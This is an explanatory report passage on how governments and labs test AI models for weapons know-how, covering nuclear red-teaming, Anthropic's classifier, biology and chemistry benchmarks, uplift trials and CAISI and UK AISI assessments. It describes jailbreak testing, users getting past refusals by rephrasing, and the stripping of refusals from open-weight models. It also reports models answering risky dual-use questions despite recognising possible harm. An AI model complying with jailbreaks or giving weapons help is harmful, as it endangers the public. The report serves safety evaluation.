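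The laboratory needs enough suitable computers, and software that can run the model without an internet connection. It must also check that the files contain nothing harmful. The legal questions are mostly about ownership and control. A company will want to know who can open the files, whether the laboratory may alter the model, and what happens to the copy afterwards. Open-weight models are easier to obtain, although some licences limit their use. The government's own models raise another concern, since an agency may have trained them on documents the public has never seen.

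Keeping valuable AI models near nuclear secrets also creates risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that unreleased model weights attract foreign hackers. The classified weapons networks are cut off from the internet, but much of the computing around them has weaker protection. An attack meant only to steal a company's model could also look like spying on the nuclear arsenal, and the U.S. government might respond far more harshly than to ordinary commercial theft. The paper covers scientific partnerships in general, but the same problem arises when a laboratory receives a model for testing.

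Once a model is inside, Biden wanted the NNSA to test it largely as it arrived and, where appropriate, again after further training or other changes that might improve its performance. The first test is closer to ordinary use, while the second gives a better idea of what a skilled and determined user could achieve, which matters most for open-weight models.

### The tests of Claude

The NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that a company can bring a closed model into a secure facility for testing. The agency began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. Axios reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

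The work continued after the pilot's planned end in February 2025. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told *WIRED* that the NNSA had since red-teamed successive Claude models in its secure cloud and sent the company feedback, according to an extract in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, so the public cannot tell how much information about nuclear weapons Claude could provide or whether newer versions could provide more.

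Much more is public about the filter that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025, which Anthropic built from the NNSA's list of warning signs.

The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so Anthropic tested the filter on new prompts that it generated from the NNSA's examples. Some were worrying and some harmless, and there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter, the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

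In this test the filter caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, because all the filter's mistakes were on worrying prompts, and it mislabeled 5.2% of those but 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless conversations would still flag none out of 80 nearly half the time.

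Small error rates matter because real conversations are very different from those in the test set. Most people who ask Claude about nuclear subjects are presumably students, engineers or readers of the news. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless conversations, there would be 10,000 false alarms, perhaps far more than the real attempts to get help with a weapon.

Anthropic saw false alarms once it began using the filter, which at first covered only a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the filter flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The filter also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers,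 who did not know it was running. These results suggest that the filter works outside the test, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

Other companies could build similar filters. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group of company and outside experts working on nuclear risks, but the Forum publishes its work only after careful review, to avoid spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it. Zhang and Henderson argue that private conversations with the government may work for a few large companies, but that smaller ones will need a clear way to ask for a test as their models improve.

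### Biology, chemistry and the appearance of weapons work

For biological weapons, the main advantage of a national laboratory is that it has scientists and working laboratories in the same place. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI to measure whether GPT-4o helped people with real laboratory work. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had slightly helped people find information relevant to biological threats, but those tests used only written tasks.

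In the new study, experts were to carry out a safe procedure made up of standard laboratory tasks and deal with problems along the way. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved people's task completion rate and accuracy. They also planned to include the model's image and speech abilities, which the earlier tests had left out. Someone in a laboratory might find it easier to show the model a failed experiment than to describe it in writing.

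Los Alamos said it was worried that AI might make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat, but the study it announced was to use experts. An expert may gain little from advice that a beginner badly needs, or may be able to use advice that a beginner can't. The eight-week trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues came closer to addressing the original worry because its participants had little laboratory experience.

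None of this work needed secret information, and a university could have done much of it. A national laboratory has a clearer advantage when testers need classified knowledge about biological or chemical threats. Biden wanted such tests too, despite the risk that other countries would mistake them for weapons work.

To check whether a model's advice on a dangerous pathogen is correct, a scientist might want to simulate the result or try part of it in a laboratory. To outsiders, this work could look very much like the early stages of a weapons programme, especially if done in secret at a laboratory known for designing nuclear bombs. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has no inspectors who could visit and settle the matter. Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge raises less suspicion of this kind, because everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear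 weapons and that these laboratories design them.

Biden's memorandum did not specify the safeguards against such a misunderstanding. Harmless substitutes, like the standard tasks in the Los Alamos plan, are one way to lower the risk. They make a study easier to explain and let researchers publish more of it. But success with a harmless task does not prove that the same person could do the dangerous one it replaces.

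### When the laboratory is also a customer

The laboratories that test AI models also use them. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS. Anthropic has made Claude available to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore. In December 2025, the NNSA asked AI developers for information on how to bring their technology into its critical operations, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025).

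This creates a conflict of interest, though a milder one than a developer's, because a laboratory does not profit from a model's sales. Its managers may still want early access to the next model, or may have told officials in Washington that their partnership with the company is a success. A finding that the model gives dangerous help could embarrass them and strain the relationship. Amazon has ties to both sides, since it supplies the NNSA's new cloud and is a major investor in Anthropic.

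Being a customer can also make a laboratory a better tester. Its scientists use the model every day and learn its strengths and weaknesses. A copy already installed on a secure computer may be easier to test than one the company has to send specially. Because the laboratories keep nuclear secrets, few organisations have more reason to worry about a model that can work those secrets out.

The NNSA's budget places the programme that assesses AI threats in the counterterrorism branch rather than the Genesis Mission, which provides some separation between assessing AI and using it. But the threat programme relies on five national laboratories for its technical work, and laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore are also enthusiastic users of AI. This does not show that any laboratory has softened a finding to please a supplier. But as long as the findings stay secret, outsiders have to trust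 the laboratories to keep the two roles apart.

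## How do the tests measure dangerous know-how?

Testers mainly measure dangerous know-how by giving a model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), having experts probe it (red-teaming), or checking whether people do a task better with the model than without it (an uplift trial). Benchmarks are the cheapest to repeat. Governments want to know whether a model would help a real person get further towards a weapon, and uplift trials come closest to measuring this. The most detailed public examples come from companies and outside researchers, but government testers use the same formats.

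### How a benchmark works

Experts write the questions and agree on the correct answers. A computer puts each question to the model, compares the reply with the answer key and reports the share the model got right. If a question needs a longer answer, a second AI model can mark that answer against the experts' guide. Writing good questions takes specialists a lot of time, but testing another model on them takes little more than computing time.

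The choice of questions matters a great deal, because a model can get clearly better at troubleshooting while its scores on knowledge questions barely change. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, compared that model with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on four benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Nova Premier scored 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry, two and three percentage points more than Nova Pro. On a test of finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, the score rose from 34% to 48%, and on another that requires written answers, it rose from 10% to 23%.

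Those knowledge questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose developers removed sensitive information before publishing it. A public benchmark can cover only knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so testers have to assume that a model that is good at one is also good at the other. A secret benchmark can test knowledge closer to the dangerous kind, but outsiders cannot check its questions.

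Most benchmarks also give the model one question and one chance to answer it. This can understate how useful the model is, because a real user could ask follow-up questions or compare several models. It can also overstate the model's usefulness. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in correct technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

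Refusals also complicate the measurement. One of the benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* scored refusals as zero, so a model that could answer but refused would get the same score as one that couldn't answer.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, the set of 322 questions about experiments that went wrong, is harder than an ordinary multiple-choice exam. Each question comes with several statements, and the model must pick every correct one and no others. Random guessing would earn full marks on a question with five statements about once in 32 attempts, compared with once in four on a question with four options and one right answer.

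Experts' scores on such a test show how good a model's score is. According to *LLM Novice Uplift*, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. The best model scored only 43.8%, but that was about twice the experts' score, and *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that the model beat 94% of the virologists. These scores date from 2025, and today's best models probably do better.

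The specialists' baseline score probably also understates what a working laboratory can do, because a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague, take longer than half an hour and try again. A model beat specialists at answering hard questions alone and under a time limit, which is impressive but a narrower achievement than being a better virologist.

### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partnership dates from February 2025 and that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed the questions. Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train models on them.

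According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions that an ordinary chemist or someone with bad intentions might ask. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can produce something useful or harmful.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. These scores are useful for ranking models, but FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so readers can't tell whether the best models do better or worse than chemists. On the virology test, even a score below 50% was about twice what the specialists achieved.

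Scale also examined how the models judged the risk of each question. Their judgements often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but said, "we actually don't see this dependency".

That finding is about the models' behaviour, not the ability that the accuracy scores measure. A developer could train its model to refuse more of the risky questions without making it any less capable in chemistry.

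Answering a risky question is not always a fault. Scale deliberately chose ambiguous questions, and most people who ask them presumably have good reasons. A model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. The worrying result is that the models' refusals bore little relation to the balance of risk and benefit.

Scale describes DualChem as a way to study how much a model could help a novice. DualChem measures this only indirectly, because it scores the model's answers rather than what a novice does with them.

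### What NIST's draft advises on benchmarks

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks of language models. The voluntary guide covers all kinds of benchmarks, not only those about weapons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts: deciding what to measure and choosing suitable benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The agency accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every goal, but considers them particularly useful to testers with little time, expertise or money.

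According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals, qualify their claims, and consider carefully whether the model can use the internet during the test. A model with internet access might look up the answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, a few of the human participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online.

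A confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. On a test with 322 questions, a score of 43.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap between the best model and the virologists. Amazon's test of finding mistakes in procedures had only 108 questions, so Nova Premier's score of 48% could be off by about nine points. Two models that differ by five points on a test that short may well be equally good.

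These margins apply if the test questions are a sample of all the similar ones testers could have written. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The second figure is the one that matters for weapons know-how, because people seeking a weapon won't ask the exact questions on the test. NIST has also observed that some published benchmark results leave out error bars and that many evaluations lack a human baseline.

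Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should treat reliability as a goal of its own. Two models can both score 50% even if one gets the same half of the questions right every time and the other gets every question right on half of its attempts. A persistent user could get a correct answer to any question from the second model by asking repeatedly. An expert might recognise the correct answer, but a novice probably could not.

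### How expert judgement becomes a finding

In red-teaming, experts follow up on a model's promising answers and record the conversation. The team then judges whether the answers are correct and complete enough to act on, and whether they add anything to what a user could already find. It compares that judgement with a threshold for unacceptable risk.

Amazon's assessment of Nova Premier followed these steps, but with set prompts instead of free conversation. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, chose 120 biology prompts that it thought would reveal whether the model could help someone. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. The paper describes the scoring as "blind", which could mean that the experts didn't see one another's scores or that they didn't know which model they were scoring.

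The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and directly answered the remaining 65% (78 prompts). It directly answered 44 of the prompts that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer, or 61% of them. The direct answers scored 8.7 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. The 61% describes the model's behaviour, and the two scores describe its ability.

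A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public sources and lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons, but called its analysis limited and exploratory. Amazon decided the model was safe to release.

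The scores alone could not have settled the matter. An average of 6.6 for completeness could mean that every answer left something out, or that some were complete and others nearly empty. The most complete answers matter more than the average, because a person with bad intentions needs only the ones that work. The experts also read the answers without watching anyone try to use them, so they had to judge whether a non-expert could "reliably" succeed.

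Red-teaming can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it takes a lot of scarce expertise. Even this small exercise required 360 assessments, three for each prompt. Most of the work must also be repeated for each new model, because good follow-up questions depend on the model's previous answers.

### Why two red teams may disagree

Two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they have different attackers in mind. A bread recipe that leaves out the oven temperature is good enough for a baker but may not be for a beginner, so two teams that agree on what the recipe says will still rate it differently if one assumes a baker and the other a beginner. Zhang lists six ways in which attackers differ: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure such as equipment, money, and time. Zhang argues that testers should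 state their assumptions about these before they begin.

The teams may also differ in skill. Someone who knows both the science and how to question a model will usually get more out of it than someone who knows only one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that testers' expertise is hard to standardise. Chance also affects the results, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

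The experts may be wrong about an answer. Virologists got most of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test wrong, so they would probably struggle to mark a model's answers to equally hard questions without an answer key. *LLM Novice Uplift* warns that even experts are becoming unable to judge models' performance reliably.

Using several markers, as Nemesys did, reduces the effect of one harsh or lenient marker, but it does not help if they all share a mistaken idea of the attacker. When two teams disagree, a reader needs to know what kind of attacker each team had in mind, how long it spent and what it compared the answers with.

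### Why uplift trials need a comparison group

An uplift trial tests people rather than the model alone. Researchers usually divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same tasks and internet access, and let only one group use AI. Without a comparison group, they could not tell whether a participant succeeded because of AI, a good website or natural talent. Random assignment spreads talent roughly evenly between the groups, so any difference in results comes from the AI or from chance.

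The comparison group also determines what the trial measures, which is how much AI adds to the resources that group already has.

These trials are slow and expensive, especially in a laboratory. They need many participants, because a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. The models may also be out of date by the time the results appear.

### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, though half were from biological fields. The researchers assigned 77 to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless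 virus.

The researchers stated in advance which result would count as the main one, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, was one of two funders with a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

Four people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five without it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

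The interval is so wide because the tasks proved much harder than expected. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the low completion rates that resulted, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

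AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a larger and statistically significant difference. That comparison is less trustworthy because the people who kept attending may have differed between the two groups.

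The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. A modest benefit is most plausible, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and participants.

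The participants' experience suggests why AI did not help more. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI found it less and less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

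### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift*, a study by researchers from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, used eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, with AI for one task and without it for the next. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and problem-solving tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.

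AI clearly and substantially improved people's accuracy, from 5% to 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The odds of a right answer rose about fourfold, from one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for about every five wrong (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but experts did better on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

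The best models often did better alone than novices did with AI help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who had AI. Some of those novices would have done better by copying a good model's answer. Their gains from using AI may therefore reflect the models' ability to answer questions more than what the novices learned.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered most of the question sets, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice lacks. Participants also knew whether they were using AI, and those who were may have tried harder or felt more confident.

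The study also reports that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This is evidence about the products they used, but it is weaker than a planned safeguard test, because a participant who got past a refusal by rephrasing the question might not have mentioned it.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 10 novices without a science background, 47 with one |
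| Tasks | Practical laboratory work over eight weeks | Questions, coding and problem-solving |
| Comparison | Different people with the internet only | The same ten people on other tasks, or different people, with the internet only |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | About 17% |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Effect of AI (95% confidence interval) | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

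### Why the two studies point in different directions

Both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. The tasks are a more likely explanation. A good answer from the model is all that a written question requires, but in a laboratory the person still has to choose the right materials, keep the cells free of contamination and notice when something looks wrong.

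People doing the computer-based tasks also received a specific problem to solve. Participants in the laboratory had only a goal, such as keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, and had to work out what to ask. A novice who does not realise that the cells are contaminated will not ask the model about contamination.

The laboratory trial's main measure was also stricter, because participants had to complete three difficult tasks. If AI helped with only one of them, the overall completion rate might hardly change. This fits the results, since people with AI did better at growing cells and reached more of the intermediate steps but were no more likely to complete all three tasks.

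One set of tasks in the computer-based study supports the idea that the comparison group matters. In a long virology exercise, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper containing the key method. The group with AI scored 53.4%, slightly less than the 58.2% scored by the group without it. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the advantage of having AI, because nobody had to search for the method. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only suggestive.

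The two results are also closer than they first appear. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit, and its combined analysis suggests a modest one. Neither study shows how much a more experienced person would gain, or how much a novice would gain from today's models.

### Guidance on uplift trials

NIST announced draft guidance for studies of this kind, SP 2400-801, on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in CAISSI's new name. The draft's recommendations may change after the public comment period.

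*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* already offers a framework, which it borrows from medicine, economics and psychology. It uses four kinds of validity, each of which corresponds to a question about a trial:

- Could the difference be due to chance? This is the laboratory trial's main weakness, because so few people finished.
- Did AI cause the difference? The laboratory trial is strong here, thanks to random assignment and assessors who did not know the groups.
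- Do the tasks represent the skill that matters? Written questions cover planning and troubleshooting but leave out practical work.
- Would the result hold for other people, places and models? Both studies used volunteers and models from 2025, so neither can answer this for a determined attacker with a newer model.

*Principles and Guidelines* adds a fifth principle, that researchers should be transparent enough for others to repeat and check their work. Hong and colleagues published their tasks, their standards for success and the assumptions behind their sample size, so another laboratory could run the same trial with newer models and more people.

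## What have governments reported from testing public models?

Britain has published the most about what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, though it rarely names the models. Public reports from the United States do name them, but mainly cover general ability and hacking. The exceptions are a test of whether models answer sensitive biological questions and a small laboratory study. Officials and Anthropic have said little publicly about testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge beyond the fact that it took place.

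### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to covering weapons know-how than the centre's other reports on Chinese models. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. NIST published the assessment on 17 July, so anyone could have downloaded the model a month before the findings came out.

Z.ai had reported no safeguard results of its own. Most Chinese developers publish little about safety, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders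 have to rely on tests run by others.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so Z.ai never saw the test questions. CAISI acknowledges that people who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service may get different results, especially on safeguards.

CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to offer its users the same version. Compression or a wrong setting can lower a model's scores, which could lead a tester to mistake a faulty set-up for a weak model. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The set-up did affect results on other mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt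 that Z.ai had supplied.

Lambert and Brand (2025), who write about open models, argued that the software engineering score in CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek was far off because CAISI had used a weak harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. They found CAISI's scores on question-and-answer tests close to DeepSeek's own. So reproducing two sets of question-and-answer scores is good evidence that GLM-5.2 was working properly when it answered questions, but weaker evidence that it was working properly on long tasks that depend on a harness. This weakness matters little for the biology test, which used questions.

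### Which filters were on

CAISI varied the models' external filters depending on what it was measuring. For the ability tests, it used versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with these filters switched off. Every version it tested still had its refusal training.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models (4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) with their filters on, as the public gets them. It tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without adding filters, because a downloaded model comes with no filters.

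This comparison fairly shows what users would face with an American company's service and with a downloaded Chinese model. It is a poor measure of how well the developers trained their models to refuse, because the American models had help from filters. It also doesn't show how much Z.ai blocks on its own service.

### What the biology test found

CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions. It asked the models these questions both directly and with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Other AI models then graded the replies, first on whether they fully complied and then on how much relevant detail they contained. CAISI measured detail by the share of relevant keywords in the reply.

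GLM-5.2 answered the questions much more often than the American models, and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI presents these results in charts and doesn't give the rates in the text. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so the model was moderately resistant to them.

The test's most important limit is that, in CAISI's words, it "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A reply can comply fully, contain all the right keywords and still be wrong. The test shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer than the American models, but not how much it knows about biological weapons or whether its answers would help anyone make one.

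CAISI's general science tests cover ordinary physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and a little below GPT-5.5 (95.5%). On a set of science olympiad problems, it scored 74.5%, compared with about 79% for both American models. These scores make it plausible that GLM-5.2 could give useful answers about dangerous subjects too, but they don't show how large the risk is.

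CAISI could have measured ability only by marking the answers right or wrong, as DualChem does for chemistry, or by testing what people could do with them. It may have done so and kept the results inside government.

CAISI also describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A determined attacker would probably do that first. The difference in refusals matters more for people who use the model without modifying it, including those who would give up after a refusal.

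### The other American reports on Chinese models

CAISI's earlier reports instead assess how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. President Trump, in his AI Action Plan, told the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. When CAISI released its first such report, on DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates".

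That report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not say in its announcement whether any of the requests concerned weapons. Like the biology result for GLM-5.2, the 94% figure measures willingness to respond.

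Two later reports contain no safeguard tests. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The results cover hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and political censorship. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models.

The V4 Pro report shows why a government might not want to rely on a developer's own tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public. On those benchmarks, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Neither result is wrong, because the two organisations gave the model different tasks. But a developer can choose tasks that suit its model, and DeepSeek's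 choice made V4 Pro look stronger. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could instead choose tasks that make it look weaker.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, not weapons know-how. But it shows that governments can report on an open-weight model before its weights are released if the developer offers it as a service first.

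### What Britain found in chemistry and biology

UK AISI has done much more to measure scientific ability. It published its first chemical and biological results in May 2024, and later that year it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of work and covers more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report's publication to 18 December 2025. The newest models in the report came out that October.

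UK AISI wrote two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models did considerably worse than the experts in 2022 and overtook them in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 1.6 times as much as the experts in biology, or roughly 61% of the available marks. UK AISI said chemistry was catching up quickly.

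Models also became better than experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model that UK AISI tested could do so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models did not outperform experts at giving advice based on photographs until mid-2025. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of photograph questions.

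Written instructions for experiments, called protocols, are harder to mark because there are many correct ways to write one. UK AISI used AI judges to score them out of ten, and a score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential. Staff then checked selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024. They were weaker at some longer design tasks. They could find the right information in online databases but struggled to put it together in the right order.

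These results are the strongest published evidence from a government that models have expert-level knowledge in these fields. The comparison with experts needs some care because the people who set the human scores had doctorates or equivalent experience, which could include four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know little about fixing an experiment that isn't working. UK AISI also says that checking the quality of AI judges remains a significant part of its work.

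Some results may also be too low. UK AISI often could not train a model further, and it did not always build the best tools around the model or give it as much computing time as possible. A skilled user who did these things might get better answers.

Readers cannot use the report to compare developers, because UK AISI does not name the models in its charts. For instance, they cannot tell how the best open-weight model did in biology, which would help them interpret CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. UK AISI has been more open about hacking, reporting in 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks. It withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, but this doesn't fully explain why it names models for hacking but not for biology.

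### From good advice to laboratory work

UK AISI also tested whether models help people without scientific training. Non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. How much this raises the success rate depends on the rate without AI. If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the AI group would have, and if only a tenth had, about 34% would have.

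This shows a clear benefit for writing. On practical work, UK AISI reports only that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for a comparison group. Those who used the model more may also have been the most determined, and might have done better anyway. The larger trial by Hong and colleagues had a comparison group and found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks.

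Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has published a small study of the same question. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The study Los Alamos announced in 2024 was to use experts instead.

Participants had to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a precursor of insulin, a task that took about three days. Five people could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group,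 but the successes it describes add up to two.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the numbers harder to interpret. The task was too easy to distinguish the groups well, since people without AI could mostly do it.

The study's observations are more useful than its numbers. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that had video and audio, participants found these features distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The final study used o1, which seemed to solve this problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that future studies should record where AI helps and where it fails, rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a government that wants to know how much a model helps will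 still need a trial large enough to measure it.

### How well safeguards held up in Britain

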